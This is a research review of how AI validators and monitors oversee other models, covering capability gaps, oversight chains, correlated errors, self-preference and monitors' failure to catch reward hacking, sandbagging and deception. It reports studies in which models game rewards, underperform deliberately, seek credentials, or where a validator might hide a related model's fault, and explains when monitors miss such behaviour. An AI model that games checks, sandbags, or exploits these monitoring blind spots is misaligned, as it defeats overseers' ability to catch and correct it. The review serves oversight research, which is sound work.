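Debate's 51.7% is by far the best result, but it is hardly better than chance, since a judge that tossed a coin would win half the time. Wargames has the worst result despite its favorable slopes, which shows that the starting ratings matter too. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because more of the flaws they planted worked. Working flaws from stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer than those from weaker ones.

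The percentages in the last column are projections. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, from Llama-3.2-3B to a version of GPT-4o, so nobody observed a 400-point gap. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that the ratings would not level off. The opponents were also told to be deceptive, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The figures don't predict how often a real validator would fail. The more useful finding is that a gap weakens a validator more on some tasks than on others, so a developer that has measured a validator on one kind of flaw can't assume the same result for another.

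### Chains of models that check each other

A developer could try to reduce the danger of a large capability gap by splitting it into several small ones. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, until the chain reaches the target. Every check has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply together the chances of success at each step. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

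Suppose both slopes are 1, the target is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and the *domain gap* (the target's rating at evading oversight minus the first overseer's rating at oversight) is zero. A single check succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each overseer faces a model only 200 points ahead of it and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 58% of the time. With three steps, each check succeeds 82% of the time, but the chain's success rate drops to about 56% because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

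The chain helps in this case because the game favors the overseer, which would beat an opponent of equal general ability ten times out of 11. Without that advantage, the domain gap would also be 400 points. A single check would then succeed about 9% of the time, a two-step chain about 6%, and a three-step chain about 3%. Before relying on a chain, a developer should find out whether its validator can reliably catch a model as strong as the validator itself.

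Anthropic uses the previous Claude model to judge the next one, which resembles a chain with short steps. The judge is close to the target in ability, so it can follow most of what the target does, and the company always has a suitable model available. But the calculation assumes that the checks are independent and that every model that passes is fit to check the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the steps may depend on each other, so that errors compound.

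Models in one lineage are especially likely to break these assumptions. If the first model has a bad habit and doesn't treat it as a fault, it may pass a second model with the same habit, which may pass a third, and every check would appear to succeed. Shorter steps wouldn't help, because the capability gap didn't cause the miss. Anthropic found that every production Claude model it tested had a habit of looking for credentials at a login screen, and a flaw like that could survive such a chain. Someone outside the chain has to look for flaws its members share and establish that the first model was trustworthy.

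### Judges go out of date

A validator can also fall behind without changing, because the models it checks keep changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. They trained each model as a judge to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style math problems. They then tested the judges on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

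All nine judges, made by applying three training methods to each of three models, did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Unfamiliarity appears to reduce accuracy, as well as any added difficulty in judging stronger models' answers, because eight of the nine judges trained on the newer answers did worse on the older ones.

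Singh and colleagues recovered much of the loss by training existing judges further on newer answers. This cut the drop from 5.5 points to 2.9 for one judge, from 3.2 to 0.8 for another, and from 1.6 to 0.4 for the third. Judges were also usually less accurate on questions absent from their training, in one case by 10.2 points.

These were small, specially trained judges, and a general-purpose frontier model may hold up differently when judging newer models' answers. But a developer that has tuned a validator on transcripts from its last model should test it again on the new one. An outsider is at a disadvantage because it can't train on the new model's answers until the developer shares them.

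### What a stronger monitor catches

The strength of the model being checked can matter more than the strength of the validator. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked each other's answers to math, knowledge and reasoning problems. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the stronger validators, rejected 68% of the wrong math answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

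Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so shared lineage may explain part of that drop. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern for nearly every checker, including those from other companies.

On problems of medium difficulty, a more capable checker helped, and checking accuracy rose almost linearly with the checker's own ability to solve problems. On hard math problems, accuracy leveled off at about 65%, where 50% is chance. On hard problems in other subjects, it barely improved. Neither GPT-4o nor a model with 7 billion parameters was much use for filtering the strongest models' answers, and GPT-4o was not much better than the smaller model. A weak outside validator may therefore be almost as good as a strong one, but a developer that needs the errors found may get little help from either.

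Similar results come from research on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested monitors of three sizes that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking. Larger monitors caught more, but going from 14 to 72 billion parameters added little. Stronger models were also harder to catch.

The largest benefit from a stronger monitor may be fewer false alarms. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, asked monitors to tell cheating from honest failure in 60 runs of a record-keeping task, 14 of which included an attempt to game the score. With one set of instructions, a monitor with 8 billion parameters caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was much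 better at the task, caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure. With only 14 attempts, these rates are imprecise.

Kezendirane then tried a kind of cheating that the instructions didn't mention. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly, but it flagged none of the 5 cases in the first test and none of the 25 in a second. In the second test, the 8-billion-parameter monitor flagged all 25 cases and none of the 25 honest runs that looked similar. However, its explanations described things that had not happened, so there is little reason to expect it to do as well on another unfamiliar case. Gemini could follow the agent's actions but still didn't count them as cheating, and more capability doesn't fix a validator that misclassifies flaws it can already see.

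A stronger monitor is also no help if the transcript doesn't contain the evidence. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models with faulty rewards on three tasks and had monitors read their reasoning. The stronger monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, caught only 18% of the reward hacking on average. It scored only 0.09 and 0.12 higher than GPT-4.1 mini on two measures that combine misses with false alarms and run from 0 to 1. It did better on the writing and coding tasks, where the reasoning sometimes contained an outline or draft it could check. On the third task, the models had learned to favor answers from Gemini over answers from Claude. Their reasoning rarely mentioned this, and the stronger monitor caught no more of it than the weaker one.

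Some flaws can't appear in a single transcript. A model that deliberately underperforms may produce exactly the same text as a model that is doing its best. Telling them apart requires comparing two runs, such as one in which the model suspects a test and one in which it doesn't. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives the best possible accuracy from one transcript as ½ + ½TV, where accuracy is the average of the share of good cases and the share of bad cases judged correctly. TV stands for total variation distance, which is 0 if good and bad transcripts look statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. When TV is 0, even the most capable monitor does no better than chance.

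Xu tested nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4, on whether an assistant had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously wrong for its field, such as a blood type in place of an address. A 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%. Xu found no link between general capability and performance, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest one. Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8% in a direct comparison. In the harder version, models performed at chance when asked to imagine a second run, but reached 90% accuracy when given a real second run and a rule for comparing the two.

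### When a weaker judge is enough

A weaker judge can be good enough if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. This works best when a simple program can do the checking. Multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorization takes far less ability than finding the factors. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that sound checkers that are easy to run and that a model can't learn to fool exist today only in formal settings, such as checking proofs with software, running programs, or applying the rules of a game. Most questions about alignment have no checker of this kind.

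Checking can be somewhat easier than solving even when the validator is no more capable than the model it checks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to very difficult math problems and then verify their own steps. All three agreed with human graders on a larger share of steps than they had gotten right, which is the condition for escaping the factor-of-two cap. But this is a low bar. A model that approved every step would agree with the graders exactly as often as its steps were right, so exceeding that figure shows only that the model flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

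Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which a model was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. In another study, on a different kind of task, models seemed to be better at producing answers than at checking them. If a question depends on a fact the judge doesn't know, seeing an answer may not help.

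A weaker judge can also be enough if it is given the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, with and without the source that an answer was supposed to follow. On one test of factual claims, the best judge without the source was 58.7% accurate, where 50% is chance, and the worst judge with it was 77.5% accurate. The judge doesn't need the whole source. In one test, judges given only the most relevant 11% found 98% of the errors that judges found with all of it.

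The target's reasoning can also serve as evidence. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors that could read only a model's reasoning did much better than monitors that could see only its actions and final answers. A weak monitor of a strong model also improved when it had more time to think, and improved faster if it could see the strong model's reasoning. Access to the reasoning helps only if it reveals what the model is doing, and in Yan and Hewitt's experiments it mostly did not.

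The developer may not need a language model to catch known flaws that leave a clear trace. In Kezendirane's main test, a check with two fixed rules did better than either monitor, catching all 14 attempts to game the score and flagging one honest failure. Similarly, even a weak outsider could reliably check a model's claim that its code passed the tests against the log of the test run. But a weak validator may fail to recognize subtle sabotage even when it can see the whole program.

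## How to measure whether two models make the same mistakes

A developer who has cases with ground-truth labels can count the errors that a validator shares with the target. It is harder to decide how much overlap to worry about, because even unrelated models will share some errors.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two unrelated models each answer 90% of questions correctly. By chance, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they are right or wrong together on 82%. For two unrelated models with 50% accuracy, this raw agreement rate is 50%. Raw agreement rises with accuracy even when the models have nothing in common, so a developer that relied on it would conclude that all strong validators are alike.

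*Error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, removes this effect:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is the share that would occur by chance given their accuracies. The result is 0 if the models overlap as much as expected by chance and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. Suppose the two 90% models each get 100 questions wrong on a 1,000-question test, and 70 of those questions are the same. They are then both right or both wrong on 940 questions, so their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67.

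Goel and colleagues identified two problems with this measure. It treats two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. It also ignores confidence, so a model that barely prefers an answer looks the same as one that is certain of it. Their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula and changes both inputs:

observed = the average, over all questions, of the sum over the options of p₁ × p₂

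expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1)

In the first line, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to an option. In the second, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct answer, and n is the number of options. The factor 1/(n − 1) is the chance that two wrong models pick the same wrong option if they choose at random. If a model's probabilities aren't available, as is common with commercial models, its chosen answer is given a probability of 1.

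In the example above, suppose each question has four options and the models gave the same wrong answer on 40 of the 70 questions that both got wrong. They then chose the same option on 870 + 40 = 910 questions. The agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01/3 ≈ 0.813, so CAPA is (0.91 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) ≈ 0.52. CAPA would be 0.68 if all 70 wrong answers matched and 0.30 if none did, while error consistency would be 0.67 in all three cases.

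When a validator can only pass or fail a transcript, there is only one wrong verdict it can give on that transcript. Goel and colleagues show that CAPA reduces to error consistency when there are two options and no probabilities, so error consistency, which is older and simpler, is enough for pass/fail verdicts.

### Stronger models share more errors

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to the models in its group from other developers. Excluding pairs from the same developer ruled out companies' reuse of their own models as an explanation for the result, but it didn't rule out distillation between companies.

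The more accurate a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of its peers. This trend held on both benchmarks and within individual subjects, and it was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary check suggested that using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty didn't explain much of the trend. They note that they showed only a correlation and tested only multiple-choice questions.

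Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much the same with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, the average rate was 0.60, compared with 0.33 if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, it was 0.42, compared with 0.127 at random.

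Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Comparing errors can thus reveal a possible shared lineage between models from different companies, and an overlap this unusually large is a good reason to ask a developer where its model came from.

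Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each trait of a pair of models adds to the rate at which their wrong answers match. The last row of the table is the sum of their separate estimates for the two models and for the combination.

| Trait of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +0.022 | +0.066 |
| Same base architecture | No data | +0.076 |
| One model is one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.055 | +0.014 |
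| Both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.135 | +0.050 |

On Helm, accuracy matters much more than a shared developer. For a target model one standard deviation above average in accuracy, switching from a validator by the same developer to an equally accurate one by a different developer would lower the rate by about 0.02. Switching again to a validator of average accuracy, also by a different developer, would lower it by another 0.08. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the developer matters more. The first switch would lower the rate by 0.07, or by 0.14 if the architecture also changed, and the second would lower it by only another 0.04.

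Helm is probably the better guide to rival peers, because it includes well-known commercial models, while the other leaderboard has mostly open models that often build directly on one another. If so, a rival peer's errors may be nearly as similar to the target's as a related peer's are. But a standard deviation on these leaderboards covers a wide range of ability, and all the models on them are now well behind the frontier.

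The third test was closer to a validator's work. Twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared those ratings with ones they had made themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, and pairs from the same company showed no clear difference. These ratings are subjective, so some of the "errors" may be different views of what makes a good candidate.

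Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors distort a judge's scores. When they used a judge model's answers as the answer key, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often largest for models from the judge's own company. The researchers recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against ground-truth labels.

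### How much of the overlap comes from hard questions

Two models can fail on the same questions more often than their accuracies predict simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 80% of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other 20% each model is right half the time, independently of the other. Both have 90% accuracy, and they agree on 90% of the questions. Chance agreement at that accuracy is 82%, so their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. This looks like substantial similarity, even though neither model's errors on the hard questions depend on the other's.

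Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that this affects both surveys. Garg also worked on the Kim study. They used item response theory, a method from exam scoring, to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. From these estimates they predicted how often each model would be right, and measured whether the models still deviated from the predictions together. Measured this way on the same two leaderboards, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

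This doesn't necessarily conflict with Goel and colleagues' finding that difficulty mattered little. They asked whether models were more similar on harder questions, whereas Jo and colleagues asked how much similarity was left after allowing for differences in difficulty.

The new method can also hide real similarity, because it infers question difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. The correlations among OpenAI's models nearly disappeared when Jo and colleagues analyzed those models alone, and reappeared as they added other companies' models. A developer that compared only Claude models with each other could likewise mistake a fault shared by the whole family for a set of difficult questions.

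Jo and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right for Helm. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters, which corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to the kinds of question they were good at, so some of their similarity does seem to come from shared origins. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors. There is therefore no neutral figure for how similar two models are, and they advise trying several defensible baselines on a varied set of models.

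Some later studies account better for the questions themselves. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how common each wrong answer was. On average, pairs gave the same wrong answers more often than this predicted, and the excess was about 14% of the largest possible. However, their baseline assumes that the two models' errors are distributed across questions independently of each other, so question difficulty could still explain part of the excess.

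Tieman and Markou also found a sign of shared errors that doesn't require labels. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately, after correcting for how often each character appeared. Pairs whose answers had less structure in common made fewer shared errors on the benchmarks, with the excess falling from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship was modest (a correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning), but it went in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. A developer could use this measure to narrow a list of possible validators before paying for labels.

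The format of a test can also produce shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which persisted for the same letters when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended mainly on one very small model. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation, hardly any pattern remained. This doesn't refute the larger surveys, but similarity tests that use multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options.

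### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some safety-critical systems ran several separately written versions of a program and took a majority vote, assuming the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for deciding when to launch a missile interceptor, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

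The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight of the 27 failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. In one case, several programmers checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

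Knight and Leveson pointed out that for someone relying on the system, it doesn't matter why the programs fail together. The same is true when two validators miss the same flaw, but the developer needs to know the reason to decide what to do about it. If both validators miss the flaw because of their training, a validator of different lineage may catch it. If they miss it because it is hard to see, changing the lineage won't help, and the developer needs a more capable validator or better evidence.

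A third possibility is that the instructions are at fault. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI agents from several companies to write programs in three languages. The 48 programs that passed the initial tests failed together 429 times in a million, against about 115 expected. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought their specification was not to blame, but language models may read it differently from the students. A validator's scoring instructions serve as its specification, so if they are vague, even unrelated validators may misread them in the same way.

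Majority voting still helped, though shared errors made it less useful than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. The average program failed 387 times in the million tests, while the average group of three failed 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed.

In an audit cited by *Three Ceilings* (2026), Kuai and colleagues attributed the dependence between model families to common pretraining text, distillation and similar alignment training. They also linked excessive approval by a judge to stronger dependence between the judge and the model it judged.

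### How many votes a panel is worth

A developer that can't find one independent validator might use a panel instead. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much information such a panel adds. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

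For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, with 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. (When two judges are equally accurate, this is the same number as their error consistency.) The average was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of votes, meaning the number of fully independent judges that would carry the same information:

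effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of judges. If the average correlation stays the same, adding more judges can't raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The first five judges already give 1.96.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error rates, making some allowance for difficulty, and their majority was right on about 94%, which is 22 percentage points higher. On two similar datasets the gap was 14 and 8 points. When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected from independent judges.

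Using different companies' models hardly helped. The average correlation between judges from the same family was only about 0.05 higher than between judges from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

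Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of counting the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even with weights set using the correct labels. One method that used the correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

Panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. But Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels per pair from the pooled human responses, as if the annotators were interchangeable. The same annotators' majority label also served as the correct answer, which probably favors them in the comparison. Part of the models' apparent error may come from reading ambiguous sentences consistently but differently from the annotators. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judges were worth only 1.99 votes on a separate test that asked which of two replies was better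 and had fixed correct answers.

Jo and colleagues' objection applies here too. Kohli allowed for difficulty by sorting the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, which may not match how hard they are for models. Finer sorting explained more of the shortfall, but at least two thirds of it remained unexplained on every dataset.

The best single judge did about as well as Kohli's panel on the first dataset and clearly better on the other two. But a developer without labels doesn't know which judge is best, and on the first dataset the panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge. When the panel was split, the majority was right only 63% of the time. A developer could send those cases to human reviewers, provided they also checked a sample of the unanimous ones.

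Other recent work points the same way:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models estimate unfamiliar quantities, averaging 15 models would have cut their bias almost fourfold if their errors had been independent. In one comparison it didn't cut the bias at all. Models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.
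- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. The human figures come from a different study, and an event that surprises everyone raises the correlation for any group of forecasters.

Asking one judge several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model. At 0.95, five verdicts are worth 1.04 independent votes by Kohli's formula. The correlations were lower for MiniMax models, at 0.66 to 0.71. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent voting would have.

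### Measuring overlap in alignment verdicts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from exam questions, short language tasks, forecasts and programs. None of these studies measured whether two validators overlook the same deception or sabotage in a transcript. Errors in judging alignment could be less correlated than errors on facts, since companies train their models to follow different rules about acceptable behavior. They could also be more correlated, if similar safety training has taught every model to look for the same obvious signs of misconduct. A developer should therefore measure correlation on the kind of verdict it needs, because a correlation measured on exam questions may not carry over.

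One way is to use planted flaws, which researchers deliberately put into a test model so that they know what a validator should find. Suppose a developer has 200 transcripts that each show a planted flaw, and a related peer misses 40 of the flaws while an outsider misses 60. If their misses were independent, about 12 flaws would be missed by both. If both actually miss the same 30, their error consistency is 0.47. Kim and colleagues' measure would not help here, because two validators that both wrongly pass a transcript have always given the same wrong answer.

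The developer should count misses and false alarms separately, since two validators can raise the same false alarms and still miss different flaws. It should also repeat the calculation within groups of equally obvious flaws and include validators from several developers, so that it doesn't confuse hard cases with shared blind spots. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 cases, but the judges in that study were wrong about a third of the time. If two validators each miss only 5% of flaws, each would miss about 10 in 200 flawed transcripts, which is too few to measure the overlap precisely.

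The developer can compare a validator with the target by having both judge the same transcripts. This shows whether they overlook the same flaws in other models' behavior, but not whether they have the same flaws in their own, because a model can detect a flaw that it shares. For example, Claude Opus 4 detected in other models a tendency to encourage delusional users that it also had.

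## How to test whether a validator favours related models

A validator that is related to the target model can go wrong in three ways. It can score the target's output too highly because that output resembles its own. It may have learned the same flaw in training and so not recognise it as a fault. Or it can detect a fault and conceal it to protect the target. A test for one of these problems can miss the others. For example, hiding the target's name does not help the validator recognise a flaw that both models share.

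### Leniency toward similar output

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the data were too limited to settle whether judges favour themselves. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave inflated scores to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

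Goel and colleagues tested whether this bias extends to any model that makes similar mistakes, whoever built it. They gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and, with CAPA, its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

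Judges' higher scores for similar models are partly deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. When Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, the correlation between similarity and judge score fell but remained at 0.60 to 0.65 for the smaller judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for those with at least 32 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%.

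This isn't necessarily favoritism, since Kim and colleagues found that a judge also passes wrong answers it would give itself. The judge misses the error either way, but hiding the author's name can't help a judge that doesn't know the right answer, while giving it better evidence can.

It is also easy to mistake quality for bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers written by models from the same four families. The obvious measure of bias, how much more often a judge picks its own family than the others, mostly reflected which family wrote better answers. Qwen, the strongest family, looked biased by 16 percentage points on this measure, while Yi, the weakest, looked neutral.

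Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and compared the judges, checking, for example, whether a Yi answer did better with a Yi judge than with the other three. Qwen and Yi each favored their own family by 7.6 points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by 3.4. Controlling for quality with human verdicts didn't shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it. Word fragments were about twice as predictable to judges in their own family's text as in other text, and allowing for this cut the estimated effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

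A validator can also favour a model from another company if that model was trained on the validator's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged these student models. They scored each pair of judges by how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the two judges' average win rate for that student. The excess was 16% to 28% for pairs that included Gemini, but close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama.

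Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using the GPT and Gemini families:

| The judge's relation to the writer of the training data | Excess win rate |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, close version (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant version (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

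The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. A rival developer's model that wrote much of the target's training text could therefore be a less neutral judge than a distantly related model from the target's own developer. However, the student models in this study were small, and judges showed the most bias toward the smallest ones.

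### Leniency toward concrete misconduct

All of those judges graded answers. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges are lenient towards related models that cheat, which is closer to a validator's work. Seven AI agents built prediction models from tables of synthetic data. Each task contained a planted shortcut, such as near-copies of the test rows in the training data, that raised the public test score but not the score on a hidden test. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged the same 1,258 runs for reward hacking.

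The GPT judge was stricter overall, so a direct comparison would have made the Claude judge look lenient toward everyone. Prasad and colleagues first measured the gap between the two judges on agents from neither family, then checked how much that gap changed on each judge's own relatives. Their published counts give these figures:

| Agents judged | Runs the Claude judge flagged | Runs the GPT judge flagged | Gap (Claude minus GPT) | Change from the neutral gap |
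|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek | 48.6% | 53.3% | −4.7 points | |
| Claude | 70.0% | 75.6% | −5.6 points | −0.82 points |
| GPT | 48.9% | 51.1% | −2.2 points | +2.51 points |

The two changes have opposite signs, but both point toward leniency for related models. On Claude agents, the Claude judge was slightly more lenient relative to the GPT judge than usual. On the GPT agent, the GPT judge was stricter than the Claude judge by only about half the usual margin. Neither change was statistically significant, since both 95% intervals (−4.16 to +2.50 and −0.14 to +4.88) include zero, but the intervals don't rule out a bias of four or five points. As another check, Prasad and colleagues had GLM-5.2, which was unrelated to any of the agents, judge every run again. It agreed with the GPT judge on 96.4% of runs and with the Claude judge on 93.5%.

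*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) used the same kind of comparison and found no detectable bias either. A DeepSeek judge and a Gemini judge differed by 0.128 points on a DeepSeek model's outputs and by 0.114 to 0.122 points on other models' outputs.

*BAITBENCH* most likely found much less bias than Goel and colleagues because its judges didn't have to rely on their own knowledge. They had the agent's code, its logs and its score on the hidden test, and it is hard to excuse a cheat that fails on fresh data. The judges in Goel and colleagues' experiment had only the answer. The *BAITBENCH* judges were also much newer and more capable. In addition, Goel and colleagues looked at similarity across dozens of models, while *BAITBENCH* looked at family membership with two judges.

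Other results also suggest that a judge's bias depends on the evidence it has. Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and more on writing. In *BAITBENCH*, the two judges agreed on about 97% of runs in two of the tasks, but on only 86% in the third, where the data were pure noise and it was harder to say what counted as cheating. Based on the published counts for that third task, the GPT judge's leniency toward GPT-5.4 was about 6 points, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only 60 runs of GPT-5.4.

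An alignment check includes questions of fact and questions of judgment. A related validator will probably report a plain fact, such as that a model deleted a log file, about as often as an unrelated one. A developer should test hardest for leniency on questions of judgment, such as whether a model was too agreeable, or misleading without quite lying.

### Flaws inherited through training

A flaw can pass from one model to another through training data that contains no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues called this effect *subliminal learning* in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else, then train a student on the remaining numbers without showing it the instruction.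 When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often says "owl."

In the standard experiment, the student starts from the same base model as the teacher, and this seems to matter a lot. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in Cloud and colleagues' tests.

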